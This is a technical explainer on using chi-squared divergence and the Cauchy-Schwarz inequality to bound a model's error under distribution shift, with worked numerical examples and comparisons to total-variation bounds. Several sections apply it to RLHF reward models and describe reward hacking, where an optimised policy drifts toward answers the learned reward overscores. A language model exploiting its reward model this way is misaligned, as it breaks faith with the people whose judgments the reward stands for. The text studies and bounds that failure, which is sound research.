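# Chi-squared divergence as a bound on error under distribution shift

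## The problem: errors measured on one distribution, consequences on another

Distribution shift occurs when people use a model in situations that differ from those on which developers fitted and tested it. The error measured before the shift is then only indirect evidence of the error after it. One way to connect the two is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average error after the shift is at most the root-mean-square error before it, multiplied by a factor that grows with the divergence. Researchers use this bound in supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples; in reinforcement learning, where a system learns which actions bring reward; and in work on language models trained against a learned reward.

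In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, developers sample pairs of answers from a starting model, ask people which answer in each pair is better, and use those choices to fit a reward model that can score any answer. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores, and its answers gradually become less like those in the reward model's training data. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes how the score then tends to keep rising while the quality of the answers, as people judge it, stalls or falls. Researchers call this overoptimisation or reward hacking.

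In their smallest experiment, which involves no language, an action is a point in a square, the true reward is a bumpy surface over the square, and the initial policy (the rule that picks actions) draws points from a bell-shaped cloud around the centre. A small neural network fitted to comparisons between such points ranked them well. The network stayed fixed as training moved the policy, but its accuracy on the policy's new points quickly dropped, and the true reward rose at first, then fell.

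A test score measured before the shift does not reveal this. Developers usually estimate a reward model's accuracy on benchmark answers, and *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that this estimate may mislead when the current policy's own answers differ substantially from them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the more general point that good prediction under one distribution does not guarantee good behaviour under another.

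Still, accuracy sometimes does carry over. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tracked a reward through 100 steps of training on questions with a known answer key, checking it on 25,600 answers from the changing policy. The average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout. This was a short run with one small language model, but it shows that a shift need not ruin a reward model. The remaining question is how much damage a shift of a given size can do.

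Let Q be the training distribution of situations (or of situations and actions), on which developers fitted the model and measured its error. Let P be the target distribution, on which the model or policy is used and its error matters. For a situation x, let f(x) be the model's output minus the correct value. E_Q[f] and E_P[f] are the averages of f over situations drawn from Q and P, respectively. The question is how large E_P[f] can be, given the size of f under Q.

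In RLHF, x is a prompt together with an answer, and f is the learned reward minus the true reward. E_P[f] is then the amount by which the reward model overestimates the new policy's average true reward. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) derives the same quantity from the full training objective. That objective also includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but the penalty is the same under both rewards, so subtracting the true-reward objective from the learned-reward objective leaves only E_P[f].

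### Covariate shift, policy shift and changed answers

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while the correct answer for each input stays the same. For example, a diagnostic model might be moved to a hospital with older patients, where the same symptoms still point to the same diseases. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training a family of reasoning models, describes a practical instance. When the developers ran RLHF on prompts outside the reward model's data, training often became unstable or collapsed, which they attributed to misleading rewards. They restricted this stage to prompts from the reward model's own dataset and removed the mathematical ones, which had lowered the score on a mathematics benchmark by 2% in early experiments.

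Policy shift is a change in the distribution of situations and actions caused by a change in the policy itself. Ackermann and colleagues treat the prompt and answer together as the input, which gives policy shift the same form as covariate shift. But its cause is different, and the difference matters. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on learning policies from recorded data, explains that a new policy leaves the training distribution because it visits different states and, more subtly, because maximising expected return moves it away. An optimiser picks actions by their estimated value, so it favours actions whose value is overestimated. An optimised policy therefore tends to end up where the estimates are too high, whereas older patients have no tendency to turn up where a diagnostic model errs upwards.

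*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting for a related reason. The data do not cover some alternatives, so nobody can check directly what would happen if the policy chose them.

A bound that holds for every f and every P also covers policy shift, even when an optimiser has in effect chosen P based on f. The Cauchy-Schwarz bound is of this kind. Because it is so general, it always has to allow for the worst case, even in the hospital, where the worst case is unlikely.

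The two shifts often occur together, since a deployed language model receives new prompts and also answers them differently. Tang and colleagues analyze them separately because their causes and remedies differ. Developers can address the first by collecting different prompts and the second by keeping the policy closer to the old one. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, found that authors in the field use "distributional shift" variously for mismatches in trajectories, visited states and datasets. They propose reserving the term for changes in a mechanism that generates the data, such as the environment's dynamics, which would exclude ordinary policy updates. The choice of definition doesn't affect a density-ratio bound, which depends only on P and Q.

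The correct answers can also change. People's preferences may shift after a reward model is trained, so that the same answer to the same prompt now deserves a different score. This is usually called concept shift, which *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines as a change in the distribution of labels given the input while the distribution of inputs stays the same. P and Q are then identical as distributions of inputs, so every divergence between them is zero, but the model can still be wrong on every input. A bound built only on the density ratio of the inputs can't account for this error without a separate term. The bounds that Chen and Xia (2026) review and extend in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* include such a term. They add a measure of how far the old and new answers differ to the training error and the distance between the input distributions.

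That extra term is also harder to estimate. *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts* (2024) observes that one can often estimate a change in inputs, because inputs from the target environment are often available even when their outcomes are not. Those inputs alone don't show whether outcomes given the input have changed, so the analyst has to assume the worst change within some limit.

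### The density ratio

Every quantity that follows comes from the density ratio, w(x) = P(x)/Q(x), which is how many times likelier the situation x is under P than under Q. For continuous distributions the notation is w = dP/dQ. Weighting by w turns averages under Q into averages under P: for any function g,

E_P[g] = E_Q[w·g].

Setting g = 1 shows that w itself always averages 1 under Q.

The ratio is defined only if P gives no probability to anything Q never produces, a condition called absolute continuity and written P ≪ Q. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, use the same requirement as a coverage condition for policies, under which the policy that collected the data must give positive probability to every action that the policy under evaluation might take. Where the condition fails, f can take any value on the uncovered situations without affecting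 the training error, so no finite multiple of the training error bounds E_P[f]. Chen and Xia show that it is also meaningless to ask whether the correct answers have changed in those situations, because the training distribution does not determine any answers outside its own range. They instead compare each target input with nearby training inputs, which requires the model and the loss to vary smoothly.

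Ackermann and colleagues note that a language model with the standard softmax output gives every possible answer a positive probability, so absolute continuity holds automatically unless sampling truncates the unlikely words. The density ratio then exists, but it can be very large. If the starting model produces some answer once in a billion samples and the new policy produces it half the time, the ratio for that answer is 500 million.

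### Four measures on one example

Suppose answers are short, medium or long. The starting model produces them with probabilities Q = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and the new policy with probabilities P = (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). The density ratios P/Q are about 0.57, 1.5 and 3.

The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between their probabilities for any one event. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences in probability across all outcomes, which is 0.3 here. The event "the answer is medium or long" attains this maximum, with probability 0.6 under P and 0.3 under Q.

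The KL divergence (Kullback-Leibler divergence) is the average log density ratio under P, KL(P‖Q) = E_P[log w], here about 0.227 with natural logarithms.

The chi-squared divergence is χ²(P‖Q) = E_Q[(w−1)²], where w = dP/dQ is the density ratio. Since w averages 1 under Q, this is the variance of w under Q. Here it is about 0.579.

Adding 1 gives the coverage coefficient, C = 1 + χ²(P‖Q), about 1.579. Expanding the square gives C = E_Q[w²], and applying the weighting rule above with g = w gives C = E_P[w]. So an answer drawn from the new policy is, on average, 1.58 times as likely under that policy as under the starting model. The bound multiplies the training error by the square root of C, about 1.26.

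| Answer type | Q | P | w | Contribution to total variation | Contribution to KL | Contribution to χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.571 | 0.150 | −0.2238 | 0.1286 |
| Medium | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.050 | 0.1216 | 0.0500 |
| Long | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.100 | 0.3296 | 0.4000 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | | 0.300 | 0.2274 | 0.5786 |

The long answers, rare in training and three times as common afterwards, make up a third of the total variation distance and over two thirds of the chi-squared divergence. The lecture notes *f-Divergence* write total variation, KL and chi-squared as averages under Q of a convex function of the density ratio w. The function is ½|w−1| for total variation, w log w for KL, and (w−1)² for chi-squared. Chi-squared divergence is the most sensitive of the three to cases that are rare in training and common in the target, because its function grows with the square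 of w, while the function for total variation grows in proportion to w and the one for KL only slightly faster.

A cruder measure is the maximum density ratio, the largest value of w, which is 3 here. It is never smaller than C, because C is an average of w. *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) describes the chi-squared quantity as a tight measure of coverage compared with the maximum ratio. A single rare answer with a huge ratio determines the maximum, but it affects C only to the extent that the new policy gives that answer.

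In the same example, a reward model can be right on average over its training answers and still be wrong on average over the policy's answers. Suppose it scores short answers 0.1 too low, medium ones 0.2 too high and long ones 0.3 too high. Its average error is −0.07 + 0.04 + 0.03 = 0 under Q but −0.04 + 0.06 + 0.09 = 0.11 under P, so it scores the policy's answers too high on average. A useful bound has to start from a measure of error in which opposite signs cannot cancel, such as the root-mean-square error under Q, which is about 0.155 here.

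### Direction

Chi-squared divergence is not symmetric. Swapping the two distributions in the example gives χ²(Q‖P) ≈ 0.392 instead of 0.579. KL divergence also changes, from 0.227 to 0.201, while total variation stays at 0.3.

The relevant direction is χ²(P‖Q), with the training distribution in the denominator, because the trouble comes from situations that are common in use and rare in training. Suppose the starting model had never produced a long answer, so that Q = (0.7, 0.3, 0). Then χ²(P‖Q) is infinite, as it should be, because the training error contains no information about the long answers, which make up 30% of the new policy's output. The reverse divergence, χ²(Q‖P), is only 0.525.

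### Conventions that differ between papers

*Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) defines the chi-squared divergence as E_P[P/Q] − 1, which equals the E_Q[(w−1)²] above. Huang and colleagues define it as half that. In their convention, the example has a divergence of 0.289, and C is 1 plus twice the divergence. They call C the L1 coverage coefficient. Their training objective uses the divergence's symbol for C. This is harmless there, since shifting or rescaling a penalty does not matter once you tune its weight, but substituting C for the divergence in a numerical bound would give a wrong number.

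Tang and colleagues call the square root, √(1+χ²), the "coverage coefficient". A coefficient of 1.26 in their paper and one of 1.58 in Huang and colleagues' can therefore describe the same pair of distributions. Other authors report the Rényi divergence of order 2, which is log C, or about 0.457 in the example. Authors also apply the names "Pearson" and "Neyman" inconsistently to the two directions of the divergence.

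Below, χ² is the unhalved divergence with Q in the denominator, and C is 1 + χ², even where the original paper uses different notation.

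## The Cauchy-Schwarz bound, step by step

The bound combines the weighting rule E_P[g] = E_Q[w·g] with the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which for any two random quantities X and Y reads

|E[XY]| ≤ √(E[X²] · E[Y²]).

Squares are never negative, so the average of (X − tY)² is at least zero for every number t. Setting t = E[XY]/E[Y²] and expanding the square gives E[X²] − E[XY]²/E[Y²] ≥ 0, which rearranges to the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The two sides are equal only if (X − tY)² averages zero, which means X is a fixed multiple of Y.

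### The uncentred form

Let X be the density ratio w and Y the error f, and average under the training distribution Q:

1. E_P[f] = E_Q[w·f], by the weighting rule.
2. |E_Q[w·f]| ≤ √(E_Q[w²] · E_Q[f²]), by Cauchy-Schwarz.
3. |E_P[f]| ≤ √(C · E_Q[f²]), because C = E_Q[w²].

The right-hand side is √C times the root-mean-square error under Q. Tang and colleagues apply this step to reward models and describe √C as an amplification factor for the model's error. The right-hand side also bounds E_P[|f|], since f and |f| have the same square, so it limits the average size of the error under P even when positive and negative errors cancel in E_P[f].

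Line 1 requires absolute continuity, and line 2 requires C and E_Q[f²] to be finite. Absolute continuity doesn't guarantee a finite C. For example, if Q and P are normal distributions with the same mean and variances 1 and 2 respectively, the density ratio exists everywhere but grows so fast in the tails that C is infinite.

The bound does not require the error itself to be bounded. Suppose situations are numbers, Q is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, P is normal with mean 1 and variance 1, and the error is f(x) = x, which is unbounded. The root-mean-square error under Q is 1 and C is e, about 2.72, so the bound is about 1.65. The true average error under P is 1. Moving P to mean 2 raises C to e⁴, about 54.6, and the bound to about 7.4, while the true average rises only to 2.

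### The centred form

A second version bounds the change in the average error. Write μ for E_Q[f]:

1. E_P[f] − E_Q[f] = E_Q[(w−1)·f], by the weighting rule.
2. E_Q[(w−1)·f] = E_Q[(w−1)(f−μ)], because w − 1 averages zero under Q, so subtracting a constant from f changes nothing.
3. |E_P[f] − E_Q[f]| ≤ √(χ² · Var_Q(f)), by Cauchy-Schwarz, where Var_Q(f) is the variance of f under Q.

This form requires the same assumptions, and it doesn't change when a constant is added to every error. That makes it suitable for reward models fitted to comparisons, because comparing two answers to a prompt gives no information about a constant added to both scores.

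The centred form gives the upper bound E_P[f] ≤ μ + √(χ² · Var_Q(f)), which is never larger than the uncentred bound. This follows from applying Cauchy-Schwarz again, to the pairs (1, √χ²) and (μ, √Var_Q(f)). But the centred bound requires knowing both the mean and the variance of the error under Q.

The table applies both forms to the example with short, medium and long answers, where C is about 1.579 and χ² is about 0.579. The last error pattern is the one that averaged zero in training.

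| Errors on short, medium and long answers | Average under Q | Root mean square under Q | True average under P | Uncentred bound | Centred upper limit | Correlation of f with w under Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.176 | 0.22 | 0.2212 | 0.2201 | 0.998 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.348 | 0.25 | 0.437 | 0.414 | −0.956 |
| −0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0 | 0.155 | 0.11 | 0.195 | 0.118 | 0.933 |

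For the first pattern, E_Q[f²] = 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.16 = 0.031, so the uncentred limit is √(1.579 × 0.031), about 0.221. The variance is 0.031 − 0.15² = 0.0085, so the centred limit is 0.15 + √(0.579 × 0.0085), about 0.2201.

### When the bound is tight

Both bounds are within about half a per cent of the true value for the errors (0.1, 0.2, 0.4), but the uncentred bound is 75% too high when their order is reversed. The equality condition explains the difference. The uncentred bound is exact when f is a constant multiple of w, meaning that the error in each situation is proportional to how much more common that situation becomes. Dividing the errors by the density ratios gives 0.175, 0.133 and 0.133 in the original order, which is nearly constant, but 0.7, 0.133 and 0.033 in the reverse order.

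In the reversed case, the reward model is worst on short answers, which the new policy gives less often, so the shift lowers the average error from 0.33 to 0.25. The bound doesn't account for which answers have the largest errors, so it must also hold when those are the answers the new policy gives more often. The bound also exceeds 0.4, the largest error on any type of answer, so that maximum would be a tighter bound if it were known.

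Line 2 of the centred derivation also gives an exact statement, because E_Q[(w−1)(f−μ)] is the covariance of w and f under Q:

E_P[f] − E_Q[f] = (correlation of w and f under Q) × √χ² × √Var_Q(f).

The inequality replaces the correlation with 1. For the diagnostic model and its older patients, the correlation may well be near zero, in which case the average error changes little even when χ² is large. Optimising against a learned reward raises the correlation, so the bound's worst-case assumption is more realistic for policy shift.

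### No smaller bound from the same two numbers

No argument that uses only χ² and Var_Q(f) can give a smaller limit on the change in average error. For any P with a finite, non-zero divergence from Q, the error function f = w reaches the limit. Its average is 1 under Q and C under P, so the change is C − 1 = χ². Its variance under Q is also χ², so the limit is √(χ² · χ²) = χ². Rescaling f gives an example for any other variance.

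Another way to write this fact is as a formula for the divergence itself, known as a variational form:

χ²(P‖Q) = sup over f of (E_P[f] − E_Q[f])² / Var_Q(f),

where "sup" denotes the least upper bound over all functions with finite, non-zero variance. Chi-squared divergence is thus the largest squared change in average that any quantity can undergo between Q and P, measured in units of that quantity's variance under Q. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) reaches the formula from a different starting point, in which χ² is the supremum of E_P[g] − E_Q[g] − Var_Q(g)/4. Replacing g with a multiple a·g turns this expression into a quadratic in a, and choosing the best a leaves the ratio above.

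Any improvement therefore has to use more information, such as a limit on the size of f, which the bound based on total variation distance uses.

Statisticians have long used the same inequality to prove that some estimates must be noisy. John Hammersley published the result in 1950, and Douglas Chapman and Herbert Robbins found it independently in 1951. *A New Lower Bound for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Based on Hammersley-Chapman-Robbins Bound* (2019) writes it as a limit on the squared gap between two means, which is the centred form squared. Rearranged, it reads

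Var_Q(f) ≥ (E_P[f] − E_Q[f])² / χ²(P‖Q).

Let f be an estimator, a rule that turns data into a guess at an unknown number θ. Let Q be the distribution of the data when the true value is θ, and P the distribution when it is θ + δ. If f is unbiased, meaning it is right on average in both cases, its averages under P and Q differ by δ, so its variance under Q is at least δ²/χ²(P‖Q). For one normal observation with variance 1 and unknown mean, this bound is δ²/(e^(δ²) − 1), which approaches 1 as δ shrinks to 0. No unbiased estimator can therefore have a variance below 1, and the observation itself is an unbiased estimator with variance exactly 1. Letting δ shrink to 0 for other smooth families gives the better-known Cramér-Rao bound.

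*A Bilateral Bound on the Mean-Square Error for Estimation in Model Mismatch* (2023) also starts from the variational form, but applies it when the assumed model of the data is wrong, which is closer to distribution shift. In the classical use, either P or Q could be the true distribution, and the inequality gives a lower bound on the variance. Under distribution shift, the variance is known, so the same inequality limits how much the shift can increase the error.

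### The worst distribution within a given distance

So far P has been fixed and f has varied. Distributionally robust optimisation reverses this. It judges a model or decision by its worst average over all distributions within a chosen distance of the training distribution. For a chi-squared ball, which contains every P with χ²(P‖Q) ≤ ρ, the centred form shows that the worst average is at most

μ + √ρ · σ,

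where σ is the standard deviation of f under Q. By the equality condition, a distribution attains this value if its density ratio is

w(x) = 1 + √ρ · (f(x) − μ)/σ.

This ratio averages 1 and has variance ρ, as required. But a density ratio can't be negative, and the formula gives negative values when ρ is large and f falls far below its average. In that case μ + √ρ · σ is still a valid upper bound, but the formula no longer defines a distribution.

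*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this construction for an agent that is unsure which state will follow its action. In this case, f is the value of the next state. The formula is exact if σ is at least √ρ/(1−γ), where γ is the discount factor that makes later rewards count less. With rewards between 0 and 1, no state's value can exceed 1/(1−γ), so this condition keeps the density ratio from becoming negative.

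*Computing lower expectations with respect to total variation distance and chi-squared divergence* (De Bock, 2026) gives the exact answer for a finite set of situations when the condition fails. Its formula is for the smallest possible average, and applying it to −f gives the largest. As ρ grows, the worst distribution puts less probability on the situations with the smallest errors. When a situation's probability reaches zero, that situation drops out, and a similar square-root formula applies to the rest.

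With errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the simple formula is exact up to ρ = 3.4. At that point the worst policy gives no short answers, 40% medium ones and 60% long ones, and its average error is 0.32. At ρ = 6 the simple formula gives 0.376, while the exact worst case is 0.366. From ρ = 9 onwards, the ball includes a policy that gives only long answers, so the exact worst case stays at 0.4. The simple formula gives 0.427 at ρ = 9.

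For the reversed errors, the centred form stops being exact much earlier, at ρ of about 0.229. A policy that gives only short answers has a divergence of just 0.429 from Q, because most training answers were short. At the example's divergence of 0.579, the true worst case is therefore 0.4, while the centred form gives 0.414 and the uncentred form gives 0.437.

Under the robust reading, guarding against shift means penalizing spread. *DARC* (2026), a method for choosing among a language model's candidate answers, derives one of its rules this way. Q is the distribution of human ratings for one answer, and the rule scores that answer by the lowest average rating within the ball. This equals the mean rating minus √ρ standard deviations, provided the density ratio stays non-negative, so the rule lowers the scores of answers on which raters disagree. With K candidates and n ratings each, setting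 ρ in proportion to log(K/δ)/n makes the score match, up to a smaller term, a lower confidence limit that holds for all the candidates at once with probability 1 − δ.

Mandal (2026), in *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data*, uses balls of this kind to decide who should receive a treatment, because agencies often design a welfare programme in some counties and then run it in others. In a partly simulated test based on California's GAIN welfare-to-work programme, Mandal trained and tested policies on different counties. Under this shift, policies chosen for their worst-case performance did better than those chosen for their average performance, and they stayed competitive when there was no shift.

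### The additive form

The square root of a product is awkward when errors have to be added over many steps, or when an algorithm has to minimise the bound. For any positive number λ, the centred form implies

E_P[f] ≤ E_Q[f] + λ·χ² + Var_Q(f)/(4λ).

This follows because twice the square root of the product of two non-negative numbers is at most their sum, applied here to λχ² and Var_Q(f)/(4λ). The bound is tightest at λ = √(Var_Q(f)/(4χ²)), where the two terms are equal and their sum is the original square-root bound. For the errors (0.1, 0.2, 0.4), this λ is about 0.061, and each term is about 0.035. Other positive values of λ give a valid but looser bound. For example, λ = 0.1 gives a total of 0.079 instead of 0.070.

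*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses an uncentred version of the bound with a free parameter β. At each step of a task, the average error in a value estimate is at most a coverage term divided by β, plus β/4 times the mean squared error on the recorded data. The paper adds these terms over the steps and sets β to match the weight that the learning algorithm already puts on squared errors.

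Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2024), in *Generalization Bounds for Causal Regression*, apply the additive form to a medical kind of problem: predicting what would happen if everyone received a treatment, from data on the people who did receive it. They put the target population in the denominator of the divergence. In the notation used here, their bound corresponds to

|E_P[f] − E_Q[f]| ≤ √(χ²(Q‖P) · Var_P(f)).

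The divergence then measures how far the data are from a randomised trial, in which it would be zero, and it stays finite even if some kinds of people never receive the treatment. But the variance is now taken under the target distribution, where nobody has measured the error, so Csillag and colleagues replace it with M²/4, the largest variance possible for a loss between 0 and M.

In the earlier case where the starting model never produced long answers, χ²(P‖Q) was infinite but χ²(Q‖P) was 0.525. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, its average can change by at most √0.525 × 0.5, about 0.36. The reversed bound is finite where the usual one is infinite, but it no longer shrinks as the training error shrinks.

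### Rare failures

Let A be an event, such as "the answer contains dangerous instructions", and let f be 1 when A happens and 0 otherwise. Then E_P[f] = P(A), and since 1² = 1 and 0² = 0, E_Q[f²] = Q(A). The uncentred form becomes

P(A) ≤ √(C · Q(A)).

The square root makes this guarantee weak for rare events. Suppose a failure has probability one in a million under Q. With the example's modest C of 1.579, the bound on its probability under P is about 0.00126, or one in 800. With C = 100, the bound is one in 100. Guaranteeing at most one failure in 1,000 at C = 100 requires a probability under Q of at most one in 100 million, which is far too small to check by sampling.

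The looseness comes from χ² itself rather than from the proof. Suppose P raises the one-in-a-million failure to one in 1,000 and leaves the relative frequencies of all other outcomes alone. The density ratio on the failure is 1,000, but χ² is only about 1, which would look unremarkable, because the failure is so rare. Knowing the maximum density ratio helps much more here. If w never exceeds 3, as in the example, P(A) is at most three in a million.

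### Choosing P after seeing f

For a fixed f, the inequality holds for every P, and only C depends on P. A developer can therefore fit a reward model and measure its error once, and the bound will still hold for whichever policy an optimiser finds that exploits the model most. With errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, every policy with C ≤ 4 has an average error of at most 2 × 0.176, or about 0.35. The highest average error that any of these policies reaches is 0.31.

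An ordinary test does not have this property. We could estimate E_P[f] for a particular policy by weighting test errors with w, but if we compare thousands of policies on the same test sample, the best estimate may be good only by chance.

Luo, Xu and colleagues explicitly require this kind of uniformity in *Algorithmic Framework for Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantees* (2018). Their algorithm learns a model of its environment and looks for a policy that does well in the model. They want a bound on the gap between a policy's estimated and true value that holds for every policy near a reference policy but needs data only from the reference policy. Otherwise the algorithm would have to collect new data for each policy it considered. They restricted the bound to nearby policies because they judged a usable bound for all policies to be very difficult or impossible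 to obtain.

Given such a limit on the error, the algorithm chooses the policy and model that together maximise the estimated value minus the limit. If the true environment is among the candidate models and the limit is zero for a perfect model, then the old policy paired with the true environment scores the old policy's true value. The chosen pair scores at least as much, and the new policy's true value is at least that score, so performance never falls from one round to the next. Regularisation based on chi-squared divergence uses the same idea of subtracting an error limit.

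### Measuring the error on the fitting data

We can choose P afterwards only if f is already fixed and E_Q[f²] is its true mean square under Q. The average squared error on the training examples is a different quantity, because the fitting procedure chose f to make it small. For example, a model that memorises its training examples has zero error on them, and substituting that zero into the bound would imply zero error under every P with finite C, even though the model may be badly wrong on new examples from Q.

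The simplest remedy is to measure the error on examples from Q that were not used to fit the model. A single confidence limit for E_Q[f²] then covers all policies, including ones chosen after seeing the result. If the developer refits the model in response, f changes and the developer needs new data to measure the error again.

The alternative is to use the fitting data and add terms to the bound to account for it. Csillag and colleagues add terms for the Rademacher complexity of the models, which measures how well the available models can fit random noise. They also add a sampling term that grows with the largest weight placed on any example and shrinks as the number of examples increases.

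Even a fresh sample can miss rare, large errors. Suppose a reward model is correct except on one answer in 10,000, where it overestimates the reward by 100. Its true root-mean-square error is 1, but a fresh sample of 1,000 answers has about a 90% chance of containing no such answer, and the measured error is then zero. A policy that gives these answers 1% of the time has a χ² of only about 1 and an average error of 1. The inequality holds even for unbounded errors, but a guarantee estimated from a finite sample needs some limit on how large the rare errors can be.

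## When the bound beats total variation, and when it loses

When the error has a known limit, a bound based on total variation distance is also available. Suppose f lies between 0 and 1 in every situation, as the probability of a wrong answer does, and write TV for the total variation distance between P and Q. For a finite set of situations,

E_P[f] − E_Q[f] = Σ (P(x) − Q(x))·f(x).

Leaving out the situations that become rarer under P can only raise this sum, because f is never negative. Setting f to 1 in the remaining situations can only raise it further. What is left is the total probability that those situations gain, which is TV. Applying the same steps to 1 − f limits the change in the other direction, so

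|E_P[f] − E_Q[f]| ≤ TV.

For continuous distributions, an integral replaces the sum. If f takes values in an interval of length R, the bound is R·TV. The bound is exact when f is 1 wherever the density ratio w exceeds 1 and 0 elsewhere. It does not use w itself, so it holds even if P produces situations that Q never does.

*Domain Adaptation with Target Information via Doubly-Anchored Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) uses total variation in this way to bound the difference between a model's average losses on two distributions. Constants vary between papers because some leave out the factor of one half in the definition of total variation. *A Generalization Theory for Zero-Shot Prediction* (2025) leaves it out, so its distances are twice those used here.

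### The effect of a better model

The total variation bound can also be written as E_P[f] ≤ E_Q[f] + TV. Training a better model lowers E_Q[f] but leaves TV unchanged. If a model makes no mistakes under Q, this bound guarantees only that its error under P is at most TV, whereas the Cauchy-Schwarz bound is zero whenever C is finite.

This happens because total variation measures how much probability moves, but not where it goes. A model that was accurate in training stays fairly accurate if the probability moves to situations that are common in training, but its error can be as large as 1 in situations that never occur there. A bound based only on total variation has to hold even when the probability moves to the situations where the model is worst.

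*A Generalization Theory for Zero-Shot Prediction* gives an additive and a multiplicative way to move an error bound from one distribution to another. The additive one requires a bounded function, and the multiplicative one requires a bounded density ratio. The Cauchy-Schwarz bound is also multiplicative, but it allows an unbounded ratio as long as C is finite.

Additive bounds have a long history in domain adaptation, the study of how to carry a classifier from a source distribution with labelled data to a target distribution without labels. *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) discusses the simplest bound that Shai Ben-David and colleagues proposed in 2010, and finds it too pessimistic because it lets the classifier's mistakes fall on any set of inputs. A linear classifier's mistakes, for instance, can't form an arbitrary pattern.

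Ben-David and colleagues therefore replaced total variation with a distance that considers only the sets on which two classifiers from the chosen class disagree. *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (Germain, Habrard and colleagues, 2015) restates their result that the target error is at most the source error, plus half this distance, plus the lowest combined error that any single classifier in the class achieves on the two distributions. Estimating the last term requires target labels. The distance is smaller than total variation when the class is simple, but it is still added to the source error, and lowering the source error does not reduce it.

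### The exact criterion

The centred chi-squared bound and the total variation bound both limit the change in average error. The chi-squared bound is the smaller of the two exactly when

σ < TV/√χ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of f under Q.

In the example with short, medium and long answers, TV is 0.3 and √χ² is about 0.761, so the threshold for σ is about 0.394. Suppose a model always fails on long answers and never on the others. Then σ is 0.3, and the chi-squared bound on the change is 0.228, while the total variation bound is 0.3. The true change is 0.2. If the model always fails on medium answers as well, σ rises to 0.458 and the chi-squared bound rises to 0.349. The total variation bound is still 0.3, which now equals the true change.

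For errors that are always 0 or 1, σ² = q(1−q), where q is the failure rate. With these two distributions, the chi-squared bound is tighter than the total variation bound for any failure rate below about 19%. It is also tighter for the errors 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, where it limits the change to 0.070. Total variation limits the change to 0.3, or to 0.09 if the analyst knows that the errors lie within an interval of length 0.3.

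How high can the threshold be? Let A be the event on which P and Q differ most, so that TV = P(A) − Q(A). Applying the centred bound to the function that is 1 on A and 0 elsewhere gives

TV ≤ √(χ² · Q(A)(1−Q(A))) ≤ ½√χ²,

because q(1−q) is never more than ¼. This is the general inequality 2·TV ≤ √χ², and it means that the threshold is never above ½.

One half is also the largest standard deviation that a quantity between 0 and 1 can have. A model that is completely wrong on half of its training situations and completely right on the other half has this standard deviation, so the total variation bound is at least as good for it whatever P and Q are. For some shifts, the chi-squared bound is at least as good for every model. If P makes half of the training distribution 20% more likely and the other half 20% less likely, then √χ² is 0.2, TV is 0.1, and the threshold is exactly ½, which σ cannot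 exceed.

For large shifts the ceiling is lower. *Bounds Among f-Divergences* (Sason and Verdú, 2015) lists a sharper inequality, which in the notation used here is χ² ≥ TV/(1−TV) when TV is above ½. It follows from the same argument, since P(A) can't exceed 1 and Q(A) is therefore at most 1 − TV. The threshold is then at most √(TV(1−TV)), which is 0.3 at TV = 0.9 and about 0.1 at TV = 0.99. The threshold can be far below this ceiling because χ² has no upper limit for a given TV.

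### A shifted normal distribution

Let Q be normal with mean 0 and variance 1, let P be normal with mean μ and variance 1, and let f be an error between 0 and 1 with a root-mean-square of 0.01 under Q. The closed form in *Practical and Consistent Estimation of f-Divergences* (2019) gives χ² = exp(μ²) − 1, so C = exp(μ²). The Cauchy-Schwarz bound on the average error under P is then 0.01 × exp(μ²/2).

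*On the f-divergences between densities of a multivariate location or scale family* (Nielsen and Okamura, 2022) gives a formula for total variation that is equivalent to TV = 2Φ(μ/2) − 1, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The average error under Q is at most the root-mean-square error, so the average error under P is at most 0.01 + TV.

At μ = 1, the chi-squared bound is about 0.0165 and the total variation bound is about 0.393, or 24 times larger. An error that grows in proportion to w until it reaches 1 far out in the tail almost exactly attains the chi-squared bound. The total variation bound is larger because it has to hold for every shift with the same TV of 0.383. In one such shift, P draws from Q 61.7% of the time and otherwise produces situations that Q never does, and the average error under P could then be about 0.39.

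The advantage disappears quickly as μ grows. At μ = 2 the chi-squared bound is 0.074 and the total variation bound is 0.693. At μ = 3 they are 0.900 and 0.876, so total variation wins, but neither is very informative because the error can't exceed 1 anyway. The criterion's threshold for σ also falls, from 0.29 at μ = 1 to 0.093 at μ = 2 and 0.0096 at μ = 3. Better training helps only a little, since reducing the root-mean-square error tenfold, to 0.001, moves the μ at which the bounds cross from about 2.99 to about 3.70.

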